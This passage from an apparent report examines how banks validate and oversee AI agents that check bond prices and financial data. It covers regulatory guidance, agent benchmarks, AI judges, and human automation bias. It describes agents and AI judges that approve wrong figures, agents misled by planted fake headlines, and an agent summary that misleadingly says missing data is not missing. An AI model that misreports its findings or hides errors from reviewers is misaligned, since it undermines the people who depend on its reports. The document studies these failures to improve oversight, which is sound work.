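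National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should also consider keeping records that let them reconstruct important actions, and having procedures to suspend an agent or reverse harmful actions. For price data, that means storing the original vendor price next to the agent's correction. If the agent overwrites the original, the bank can't reverse the correction or prove that it was made.

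In April the agencies also promised a joint request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including agents. As of mid-November 2026, they do not appear to have issued it. They could usefully ask whether banks should validate an agent together with the models it can overrule.

The FDIC has issued a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the agency mentions agentic AI among emerging threats and asks how examiners can tell badly managed technology from properly controlled experiments. The answer could affect a bank that wants to try out a validation agent, but it wouldn't settle how the bank should validate the agent.

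### Room to adopt, or a gap to fill

Some read the April exclusion as a sensible way to leave room for a changing technology. In its news release, the OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of its effort to tailor supervision and reduce unnecessary burden. A detailed standard for agents might have quickly become outdated. If a validation takes six months and the developer replaces the underlying model after four, the finished report describes a system the bank no longer uses.

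Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need. He made this case before the OCC's framework came out. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes the OCC's approach as technology-neutral, because examiners look at the risks of a particular use and don't restrict it just for being new.

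The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that banks still have to face the risks, regardless of what the agencies left out.

What banks lost is probably, above all, a default owner for agents. A new model normally goes to the validation team, but an agent that isn't officially a model may go through the technology purchasing process, where people check its security and price. The valuation team may then be the only one checking whether it gets bond prices right. Banks lost less guidance on testing, because the 2011 guidance didn't tell them how many test cases to run or what error rate to accept, and they can still apply an inventory, independent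 testing and effective challenge to an agent.

A large bank can fix this by changing its own policy to require that any tool able to overrule a model get the same validation as a model. A small bank with no validation team has a harder problem, and an official minimum standard would help it more. The OCC's framework gives such a bank a list of topics, but the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, so a bank that covers every topic still can't be sure its examiner will be satisfied.

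### Supervisors who include AI

Supervisors elsewhere have mostly kept AI within their general guidance. In the UK, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative output, which matters for price checks because a conclusion such as "89.40 is genuine" is a qualitative judgement. The US definition covers only quantitative estimates, so some of an agent's conclusions might have fallen outside it even without the exclusion.

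SS1/23 also requires a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, but the people who own individual models remain responsible for them. In the bond example, the senior manager would have to explain why the framework let an untested agent overrule a tested detector, and the head of valuation would have to explain the price.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. The regulator published the final text in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to insurers as well as banks, and the regulator will expect them to do more work on riskier models.

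The Monetary Authority of Singapore has drafted guidelines specifically on AI risk, and they cover AI agents. Under the draft, a firm would judge how much each use of AI matters by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The reliance test suits validation agents well because two banks could use the same agent differently, even on the same bonds. A bank that lets the agent release prices relies on it far more than one that treats its conclusion as a second opinion.

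In Hong Kong, the most relevant text for a price check is probably the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2019 circular, which sets out 12 high-level principles on AI. Under these principles, the board and senior management are accountable for the outcomes of AI, and banks should validate it rigorously. The authority's August 2024 circular on generative AI concerns consumer protection, and recommends a human in the loop in the early stages of customer-facing uses. The Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates brokers and fund managers there, issued a circular on language models in November 2024. It treats investment advice as high-risk, but an internal price check does not clearly fall into that category.

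| Text | Status | Would it cover the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance (SR 26-2) | Published April 2026, not enforceable | No |
| UK SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Very likely, at banks within its scope |
| Canada E-23 | Final, takes effect May 2027 | Yes |
| Singapore AI guidelines | Draft of November 2025, with consultation to January 2026 and a proposed 12-month transition | Yes |
| Hong Kong principles | Issued in 2019 | Yes, in general terms |

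An international bank could therefore have an agent that counts as a model in Toronto but not in New York. Keeping separate inventories would be awkward, so the bank will probably adopt the broader definition everywhere. If so, the US exclusion will matter most to banks that operate only in the United States.

### When a price becomes risk data

The Basel Committee's principles on risk data, called BCBS 239, apply to the data that banks use to measure and report risk, whether or not the software handling the data counts as a model. The largest international banks had to comply by January 2016, and national supervisors can extend the principles to other banks. Among other things, banks should keep risk data accurate, complete and up to date, and be able to produce figures at short notice in a crisis.

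A wrong price can do more damage in a risk system than in a valuation, because it stays in the price history. Banks often estimate possible losses from the worst days of the past year. One common measure, expected shortfall, averages the worst 2.5 per cent of days, or about six days out of 250. If the bond's six worst daily falls averaged 1 per cent, the expected shortfall on a holding worth 9.84 million is about 98,000. The false fall to 89.40 replaces the mildest of the six, say 0.8 per cent, with a loss of 9.1 per cent. This raises the average to nearly 2.4 per cent and the expected shortfall to about 235,000. It stays that high for a year unless someone also corrects the price history. In a portfolio of hundreds of bonds, one such error would matter much less.

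Rejecting a real price move is probably worse than accepting a false one. If the bond had really collapsed and an agent had "corrected" 89.40 back to yesterday's price, the bank's worst day would have disappeared from the record. The estimate would stay near 98,000 when it should be 235,000. People are less likely to question a low risk figure, so a validator should test separately how often an agent rejects genuine large moves.

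BCBS 239 also asks banks to reconcile risk data with other sources, including accounting data where appropriate. This catches errors when two departments hold different numbers, but it wouldn't catch 89.40 if the accounts and the risk system both took their price from the agent. The principles favour automation for most processes because it reduces errors, but allow for human intervention where professional judgement is needed. That division was fairly clear in 2013, but a validation agent automates some of the judgement, so a bank has to decide again where it wants a person to intervene.

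Banks have struggled to meet even the older expectations. In 2023 the Basel Committee reported that only two of the 31 large banks it had assessed fully complied with all the BCBS 239 principles. In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published a guide to what it looks for. The guide adds no legal requirements, but it is more specific than BCBS 239 about who does what. It calls for named members of the management body to take responsibility, for data owners in the business, and for a separate function to validate how the bank handles its risk data.

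The ECB also wants banks to record data errors and deal with their causes. An efficient agent could make that harder. If it repairs 40 swapped digits from vendor A every night without reporting them, the prices in the risk system will look clean, and nobody will have a reason to ask the vendor what is wrong with its feed. If the agent is unavailable one night, all 40 errors will reach the risk system. The bank should count the agent's corrections by source and give the total to whoever manages the vendor's contract.

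## Tests of AI agents that check financial data

A bank that has to design its own controls for an agent needs to know how often agents get figures wrong and which mistakes they make. Several researchers have tested agents on company accounts because the accounts are public and the right answers are usually on record. Slightly before these tests, Park (2024), in *Enhancing Anomaly Detection in Financial Markets with an LLM-based Multi-Agent Framework*, described an early version of a team of agents that checks market data. Park was then working at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

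### Park's multi-agent design

The agents start work after an ordinary statistical test raises an alert. One agent turns each suspect number into a question in plain English, using a description of the data series that gives its name, source and currency. For a 20.47 per cent fall in a share index, the question is whether the index really fell that much that day, and whether the number is a percentage or a change in points.

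Three "expert" agents then answer the questions. A web agent searches press releases and news. A second agent consults the institution's own documents, which might include notes on earlier data problems and letters from data providers. A cross-checking agent compares the number with another data source or, if there is no exact match, with a similar series, such as another index of the same market. Each agent must answer "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain" and give its reason in one sentence.

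Another agent summarizes these answers for a panel of "management" agents. In Park's demonstration, these played a financial market economist, a macroeconomist and a statistician, with a moderator to run the discussion and a critic to look for weaknesses. Once the panel agrees, the report goes to a human analyst, who decides what to do.

This puts a human in the loop only at the end, after the agents have reduced the evidence to a few paragraphs and endorsed them.

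### An error in Park's demonstration

Park tried the design on daily values from 1980 to 2023 of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The statistical test had a deliberately high threshold of 10 standard deviations and found three real moves, including the crash of October 1987. Park also deleted the values for three other days to see whether the agents could tell missing data from a real extreme.

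All three expert agents confirmed the real moves. The web agent and the in-house agent answered "uncertain" about the gaps, which was sensible because news stories rarely explain why a database is missing data. The cross-checking agent looked up the missing days on Yahoo Finance and returned a value for each.

At least one of those values was wrong. The agent gave 2,711.02 for 12 March 2020, but the index closed that day at 2,480.64, down 9.5 per cent, according to *Dow Suffers Worst Loss In Over 30 Years* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2020). The agent's number was the next day's close, which appears in *stock indexes roar back after grim day* (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette), so it had probably used the right series but the wrong date. An analyst who filled the gap with 2,711.02 would have recorded a fall of about 1 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

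None of the later agents noticed the error. The summary repeated the number, the three managers called the report accurate, and the critic found "no apparent doubts". They discussed the text of the summary and did not go back to the data. A simple stale-price check would have caught the error, because the wrong value meant that the index had closed at exactly 2,711.02 two days running. A test for large moves would have missed it, because the wrong value made the market look calmer than it was.

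The summary for the analyst also stated that values for the three days were available, which "negates the assumption of missing data". The values were available on Yahoo Finance but still missing from the data that Park had asked the agents to check. A reader in a hurry could easily conclude that nothing needed repair.

Park presents the exercise as a demonstration, and it shows that the parts can work together. Park did not measure how often the agents missed problems or raised false alarms, or how much time they saved, and did not compare them with analysts. Park inserted blanks but no wrong numbers, so the agents never had to reject a plausible false price. The real market moves in the test were also among the most famous in history. The agent that wrote the questions mentioned Black Monday before any agent had searched for it, presumably because the underlying model's training data covered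 it. Such knowledge would be little help in checking the price of a corporate bond that trades twice a month.

Later accounts have overstated the result. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2024) credits the framework with "significant improvements in anomaly detection", but a standard statistical test did all the detection.

### Planted errors in company accounts

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured misses and false alarms by planting errors in the annual accounts of 43 large US companies. Each altered set had one number changed, usually by 0.5 to 20 per cent. The task resembles reconciliation, because many of the errors break a link between two statements. For example, the cash balance at the end of the cash flow statement should match the one on the balance sheet.

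Panda ran 14 tests of language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 altered ones. In nine of these tests, the model flagged between 95 and 100 per cent of the clean accounts. A model that flags almost everything will miss few errors, but an analyst still has to check almost every set of accounts.

One model did much better, catching all 62 errors with no false alarms. However, some of the planted errors were easy to spot for the wrong reason, such as a figure of $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, the same model caught 79 per cent of them and missed 13. The test also included only 43 clean accounts, so the absence of false alarms is statistically compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 8 per cent.

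The instructions probably caused many of the false alarms. One instruction was to check whether the items in a group added up to the subtotal, but the accounts did not always show every item. A model that followed this literally would find a discrepancy in correct accounts. A validation agent could make the same mistake if it were instructed to check that two vendors' prices matched and only one vendor included accrued interest.

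Panda also tested ordinary software with 15 fixed checks. It caught 52.8 per cent of the full collection of 1,942 planted errors and raised no false alarms. It found every broken link between statements but only 14 per cent of the inconsistencies between one year and the next. With 30 checks, the software caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, because some of the added checks needed figures missing from the data. This suggests that a sensible approach for market data is to have software enforce the relationships that must always hold and an agent investigate those that hold only if the data are complete.

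*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found almost the opposite problem in an earlier test. Models rarely flagged error-free accounts, but they struggled to identify and correct the errors in the others. Accuracy fell further when a statement contained several errors. The test included older models such as GPT-4 and used different data and instructions, so it's unclear which difference mattered most. A false alarm rate describes a model with a particular set of instructions and data format, so a firm that changes either should measure it again.

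Errors that span several documents seem even harder for models to detect. *FinAuditing* (2025) tested models on real filings whose figures form a hierarchy, and Panda reports that accuracy fell by 60 to 90 per cent on tasks spanning several documents. A price that passes from a vendor to a valuation system and then to a risk report poses a similar difficulty.

### Correct figures with the wrong meaning

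In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on collecting figures from company filings. The models had to answer 540 questions from 2,163 documents. Each agent searched the documents, quoted the relevant lines, did any necessary calculations and wrote a short report with its sources. The researchers checked whether the digits in each answer matched the source and, separately, whether the number meant what the agent claimed.

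One question asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive, a games company, the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number was in the filing, but it covered only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

This kind of mistake is hard for a human reviewer to catch because the evidence is real. A reviewer who opens the cited document will find the number 256 there and may approve the answer. The equivalent in a price check would be a real quote for a different bond from the same issuer.

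The agents rarely copied numbers wrongly. Of the claims the researchers could score, the digits and arithmetic matched the source in 99 per cent of Claude's and GPT's and 95 per cent of DeepSeek's. About 6 per cent of Claude's claims, 5 per cent of GPT's and 15 per cent of DeepSeek's passed this check but failed the check on meaning. On questions about group holdings, fewer than half of each agent's claims referred to the right holding. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only nine usable groups, but all three agents had the same difficulty.

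Claude also misread units. In one case it read $542 as $0.54 million because it assumed the column was in thousands. A range check would probably catch an error that large. It would be much less likely to catch Claude's error on Prudential's holding in Broadcom, where Claude gave one manager's 23.2 million shares instead of the group's 28.5 million.

The agents could search only in a fixed way, and in a separate trial with standard queries, this method found all the necessary passages for just 57 per cent of the questions. An agent with better tools might make fewer mistakes. But evidence in market data is often incomplete, and when it is, an agent should escalate. Claude and GPT declined to give about 17 to 18 per cent of the figures requested, and DeepSeek declined 3 per cent. DeepSeek also made the most errors, although three agents are too few to show that declining less often caused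 this.

None of these tests had human analysts do the same task for comparison.

| Test | Data | What it tested | Misses or wrong answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 demonstration | Three real moves and three deleted values | A team of agents | Not measured, but at least one replacement value was wrong | Not measured |
| Planted errors, best model | 43 clean and 62 altered sets of accounts, with rounded figures | One language model | Missed 21% | None in 43 |
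| Planted errors, nine other runs | The same accounts, before rounding | Language models | Probably few, as they flagged almost everything | 95–100% |
| Planted errors, fixed checks | 43 clean and 1,942 altered sets | Software with 15 rules | Missed 47% | None in 43 |
| Figures from filings | 540 questions on 2,163 documents | Three agents | 5–15% of scored claims had the right number but the wrong meaning | Not measured |

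### Other errors that affect oversight

An agent may invent its evidence, for example by citing a quote that no dealer gave. Software can catch much of this by opening the cited source and looking for the number. An invented explanation is harder to catch because there may be no single source to compare it with. Payzun and colleagues warn that AI judges may score an answer higher because it has confident references, even if those references are false.

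The agent in the bond example drew the wrong conclusion from a real headline. A false headline may also mislead an agent. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position in a share and one fake headline, and all three sold everything. All three also sold everything when given the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. These were trading decisions, so the result doesn't measure how often a validation agent would accept a wrong price. But a validation agent that looks for news to explain a price also relies on headlines and press releases.

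Anyone who profits from a wrong price has a reason to plant a story that supports it. Checking the story's source and looking for confirmation elsewhere both help. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described both precautions. A firm that copies such a design for price checks would have to add any missing precaution itself.

Confirmation from several sources is weak evidence if the sources are not independent. Ten websites may carry the same press release, and an agent that counts them will report ten sources. Park's expert agents had a milder version of this problem. The agent that consulted in-house documents could also search the web, so it might have found the same articles as the web agent. The web agent supported the S&P 500's fall in 1987 with a figure for the Dow Jones, a different index. The summary correctly stated that "all experts"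 had confirmed the fall, but this made the evidence sound broader than it was. An audit log that lists the original source behind each confirmation would make such overlaps easier to see.

Agents can also give different answers to the same question. Panda and Zhu and colleagues scored each model once per question, so their results do not show how much the answers would vary. This matters because staff can run an agent again when they don't like its answer. Suppose an agent clears a given wrong price one time in five. If an analyst runs it up to three times and stops when it clears the price, the chance of a wrong clearance rises from 20 per cent to about 49 per cent, assuming the runs are independent. The log should therefore keep every run, including those that ended in escalation.

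### Whether a second agent can check the first

Some of the best results for AI judges come from programming. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews a study in which one agent judged other agents' work on 55 software tasks. The judge could follow each step of the work and use tools. In one comparison, it disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3 per cent of the time, while a language model that saw only the finished work disagreed 31 per cent of the time.

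Software is unusually easy to judge because the judge can check whether a program runs. A judge can check a bond price only if it has access to a fresh quote or a later trade. The results can be much worse when the task needs more interpretation. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate 15 trading designs for safety, it disagreed with human experts on 53 per cent of the individual ratings.

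Debate between agents can help. In one system Yu describes, a panel of agents with different roles discussed each answer, and their scores tracked human judgements about 10 to 16 per cent more closely than a single agent's did. The benefit shrank when all the agents had the same role. But those agents were judging the quality of written answers, where a different point of view is useful in itself. Park's panel had different roles too, but still approved the wrong index value. Agents in different roles, such as an economist and a statistician, have no way to discover that a date is wrong if they all read the same summary.

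Another system in Yu's review uses a critic to find faults in the first agent's judgement. For price checks, this seems more promising than a general discussion, provided the critic can look up data. Park's critic could have caught the error by fetching and comparing the closing values for 11, 12 and 13 March.

AI judges also tend to favour long answers and text that resembles their own. Yu cites research in which even a meaningless response won high rankings from a GPT-4 judge. Payzun and colleagues add that persuasive reasoning can earn a good score even when the conclusion is wrong. They recommend using different models as judges, comparing the judges' scores with those of experts, and sometimes hiding the first agent's reasoning from the judge.

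Using different models may help less than it seems. Wang and Saxena cite several studies in which language models' errors coincided. In one, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In another, AI traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and the more capable models behaved more alike. The 1.4 figure comes from forecasting rather than price checking, so a firm shouldn't use it in its own calculations. The firm could instead plant errors in a dataset, have both of its agents check it, and count how many errors both miss.

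A checker's average accuracy can also hide a serious weakness. Zhu and colleagues used software to mark their agents' answers against the correct ones, and a financial analyst then reviewed a sample. Overall, the software wrongly accepted the meaning of about 5 per cent of the claims it passed. For group holdings, though, the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled claims that the software had accepted. The checker was weakest on the questions that were also hardest for the agents, where a firm would most want a second opinion.

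### From a benchmark to a live control

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Its scores can mislead a firm about workload because errors are usually much more common in the test than in real data. For example, an agent that caught 79 per cent of errors and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of clean records would flag about 49 real errors and one clean set in Panda's 105 sets of accounts, so nearly every alert would be right. If it checked 10,000 prices a night with the same accuracy, and 20 were wrong, it would catch about 16 errors and raise about 200 false alarms. Only one alert in 13 or 14 would be a real error.

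The score also depends on how the researchers marked the answers. Zhu and colleagues looked at answers their marking software had failed and found 18 kinds of fault in the software. Fixing these faults raised the share of Claude's claims that passed the check on meaning from 70.8 to 93.8 per cent, without any change in the answers. A firm that had read only the first figure might have rejected a useful agent. Before comparing two products on a benchmark, it would be worth having someone check a sample of the marking by hand.

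Testing on past data creates another problem, because a model may have seen the answers in training. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents and found that 50 reported splitting their data by date to keep the test period separate. The other 30 may have done so without reporting it. A live validation agent has to judge new prices that were not in its training data, so the fairest test would use records created after the model's training ended.

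Benchmarks also tend to test a model in isolation. Payzun and colleagues describe benchmarks as samples of what a system can do, and point out that a new model may score higher but be worse at using tools or escalating when it should. They suggest that after each change, firms rerun cases the system previously got right, its known failures and its riskiest situations. A valuation team might include the bond at 89.40, a real price collapse on a day with no news, and a night when one vendor's feed doesn't arrive.

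The firm would also need to include its own escalations in the test. If an agent declines to decide 17 per cent of 2,000 monthly alerts, analysts receive 340 cases, which are probably harder than average. A benchmark may count these cases as correct refusals or leave them out of the accuracy figure. In a live control, the final error rate depends partly on how well analysts resolve these cases.

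## Experiments on how well people review automated conclusions

An analyst who takes over an escalated case, or approves an agent's conclusion, can also make mistakes. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for decades in aviation, medicine and security screening, and accounting researchers have more recently run experiments with auditors. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which market data staff review an agent's conclusions, so for now firms must rely on results from other jobs.

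### Automation bias in experts and beginners

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments with automated aids and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not point it out. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. An analyst makes an omission error if they never look at a bad price because the agent cleared it, and a commission error if they read the note about the downgrade and approve 89.40.

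They conclude that automation bias occurs in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions do not prevent it, which is discouraging for a firm that plans to rely on training. They also discuss complacency, in which people monitor a system too little. It arises when other tasks compete for their attention, as they did for the Citigroup desk covering for absent colleagues, and practice alone does not overcome it. The EU AI Act's aim of keeping overseers aware of automation bias therefore looks like a weak safeguard.

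A more recent trial suggests that language models cause similar problems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, while the others scored about 85 per cent. But no group worked without AI, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading the doctors and how much from the loss of good advice.

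### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping photographs of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

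People who review an agent's conclusions are also looking for rare mistakes, which become rarer as the agent improves. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 alerts a month, and an upgrade cuts its wrong conclusions from 200 to 20. If analysts missed errors at the same rates as the people in that experiment, they would miss 32 errors a month before the upgrade and 6 after it. The upgrade is worth having, but the analysts would now miss almost a third of the errors instead of about a sixth, so a firm that measured their performance before the upgrade would overestimate how much protection they give.

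The effect may be far stronger for errors rarer than one in a hundred. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a mobile game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared, so an analyst who sees stale prices every day might still overlook a rarer error, such as a price in the wrong currency.

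Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners, who have more at stake than players of a game, also miss rare targets.

Slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including a compulsory delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at. Filming people made them find more targets overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

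The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. It returned when a second group also had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. A valuation team could still use the picking step by asking an analyst to choose the least convincing clearance in each batch of 20 and get a dealer's quote for it. The decision would then rest on the quote, and the analyst's expectation that the agent is usually right would have less influence.

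### Whether planted errors help

Many countries require airports to use software that projects a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Airports use this mainly to train and monitor staff, but it might also help screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues tested this general idea with students.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Ten per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays to 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the tests, the students found more of the real Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, the detection rate rose from 68 to 76 per cent.

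The improvement did not extend to targets that the researchers never planted. In an experiment, 160 students had to look for both Ts and Os, and those whose planted targets were all one letter got no better at finding the other. The average gain was 0.82 standard deviations for a letter that made up all the planted targets and 0.25 for one that made up a fifth of them. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests, rather than inspecting more items.

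If a firm plants only prices with swapped digits, its analysts may get better at spotting those but not at spotting a price that wrongly includes accrued interest. It would be wiser to plant a mix of errors from the firm's own history. Even so, the results give little reason to expect analysts to get better at detecting an error nobody has thought of.

Planted targets were also very frequent in these experiments. The first had one for every five ordinary displays. At that rate, an analyst who reviews 400 conclusions a day would have 80 extra cases to review. Few valuation teams could take on that much extra work, and the experiments don't establish whether two or three planted errors a week would affect attention at all.

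Other evidence is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. This also increased false alarms, which did not happen in Becker and colleagues' experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people read each scan. Planted errors are probably more useful for measuring detection than for improving it. If a firm plants 50 wrong prices over a few months and its analysts approve 20 of them, it learns roughly how often they miss such errors, even if their attention does not improve. It could not learn this from its approval records.

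### Whether people and AI do better together

The usual reason for adding a reviewer is that a person and an AI system together should make fewer mistakes than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that statistically summarizes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared these results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

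| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI usually improved people's results, but when the AI was better at the task than the person, the person usually made the AI's results worse. In one experiment, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds in the same experiment, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people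 who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

In a valuation team, how much an analyst's approval adds probably depends on whether the analyst knows or can find out something the agent can't. Approval is unlikely to add much when four vendors agree on the price of a government bond, but it could add a great deal when the only current price is doubtful and the analyst can call a dealer.

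In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, but this came from four results and could easily be chance. Despite this thin evidence, dividing the work is attractive for price checks, where an agent could gather the vendors' prices and their dates while the analyst calls dealers.

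The averages also combine studies with very different results, and chance explains almost none of that variation. The AI systems tested were also older than today's agents. If agents now outperform analysts on routine alerts, the pattern in these experiments implies that routine approval has become less useful. It would still be unclear who should handle escalated cases, which the agent has by definition declined to decide.

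### Explanations, time and deciding first

An agent normally gives the reviewer reasons for its conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

One possible reason is that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). The downgrade story attached to 89.40 is this kind of explanation. The date on vendor B's price would have been more useful, because an analyst can check a date in a few seconds.

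Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. Taken together, these three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion with an explanation did, but people still accepted some. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A firm that chooses a review screen by surveying its analysts may therefore pick the version with which they catch fewer errors.

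For the bond, the analyst would see 89.40, yesterday's 98.35 and the two vendors' dates, and write down "probably a typing error" or "probably genuine" before opening the agent's note. This takes longer than reading the note and clicking "accept", so a firm would probably reserve it for large moves. The firm can also use these first judgements to check how often the analyst defers to the agent. If they differ from the agent's conclusions in 10 per cent of cases but the final approval rate is 99.9 per cent, the analyst is accepting the agent's conclusion in nearly every case where they first disagreed.

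It is less clear how much extra time alone would help. An analyst can't get a dealer's quote in 72 seconds, so some minimum is necessary. But the compulsory delays in the search experiments did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and lapses of attention may matter more than haste. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare ones to drifting attention. Doubling the time per alert to 144 seconds could make attention drift more if the analyst can only use the extra time to reread the agent's note. Giving analysts fewer alerts, with a specific check for each, seems a better use of the same hours.

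### When people reject correct conclusions

Reviewers can also trust automated conclusions too little. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors gave less weight to evidence against a client's figures when it came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper version of the study, describes how 170 audit seniors (auditors a few years into the job) reviewed a bank's allowance for bad loans. All received the same evidence from their own firm that the allowance was too low, with the same wording about how accurate that evidence was. Half were told that it came from the firm's valuation specialists and half that it came from the firm's AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the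 collateral behind its loans. In one version, loan officers used their judgement and various methods. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly.

When the bank had used the systematic method, the auditors proposed smaller corrections to its figure if the evidence came from an AI than if the same evidence came from a specialist. When the bank had relied on loan officers' judgement, the source of the evidence made no such difference. This is worrying because the bank had chosen the market data itself, and a systematic method can still give a biased answer.

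Similarly, in a price check, an agent might correctly challenge a vendor's price, but the analyst might side with the vendor after it replies with a detailed description of its pricing method. The bad price would then go into the fund's valuation.

Overruling a good agent too often can cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose an agent gets 950 out of 1,000 conclusions right. Analysts catch 20 of its 50 errors but also reverse 4 per cent of its correct conclusions, or 38, so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 68. If the wrong reversals only prompt calls to dealers, the firm wastes 38 phone calls, but if they make the fund carry forward yesterday's price, some investors will trade at the wrong value. A firm should therefore record wrong reversals as well as wrong approvals.

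*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, describes aversion to algorithms as highly dependent on context. Commerford and Ulla, two members of the *Man Versus Machine* team, later ran two experiments on valuing a patent, one with experienced auditors and one with business graduates acting as managers. Both groups relied more on an algorithm that learns from new information than on a static one, and the gap was widest when the patent's value was most uncertain, according to a summary by Gies College of Business (2025), *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises*.

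That preference may be sensible if the algorithm does learn. But many validation agents run on a model that doesn't change between updates, and a vendor might still describe one as "continuously learning". Analysts could then trust it most on thinly traded bonds, where the evidence is poorest and its mistakes are hardest to see. Ulla concludes that a firm's description of its system affects how much people rely on it. An accurate description for analysts would include the kinds of bond on which the agent has done badly in tests.

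### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

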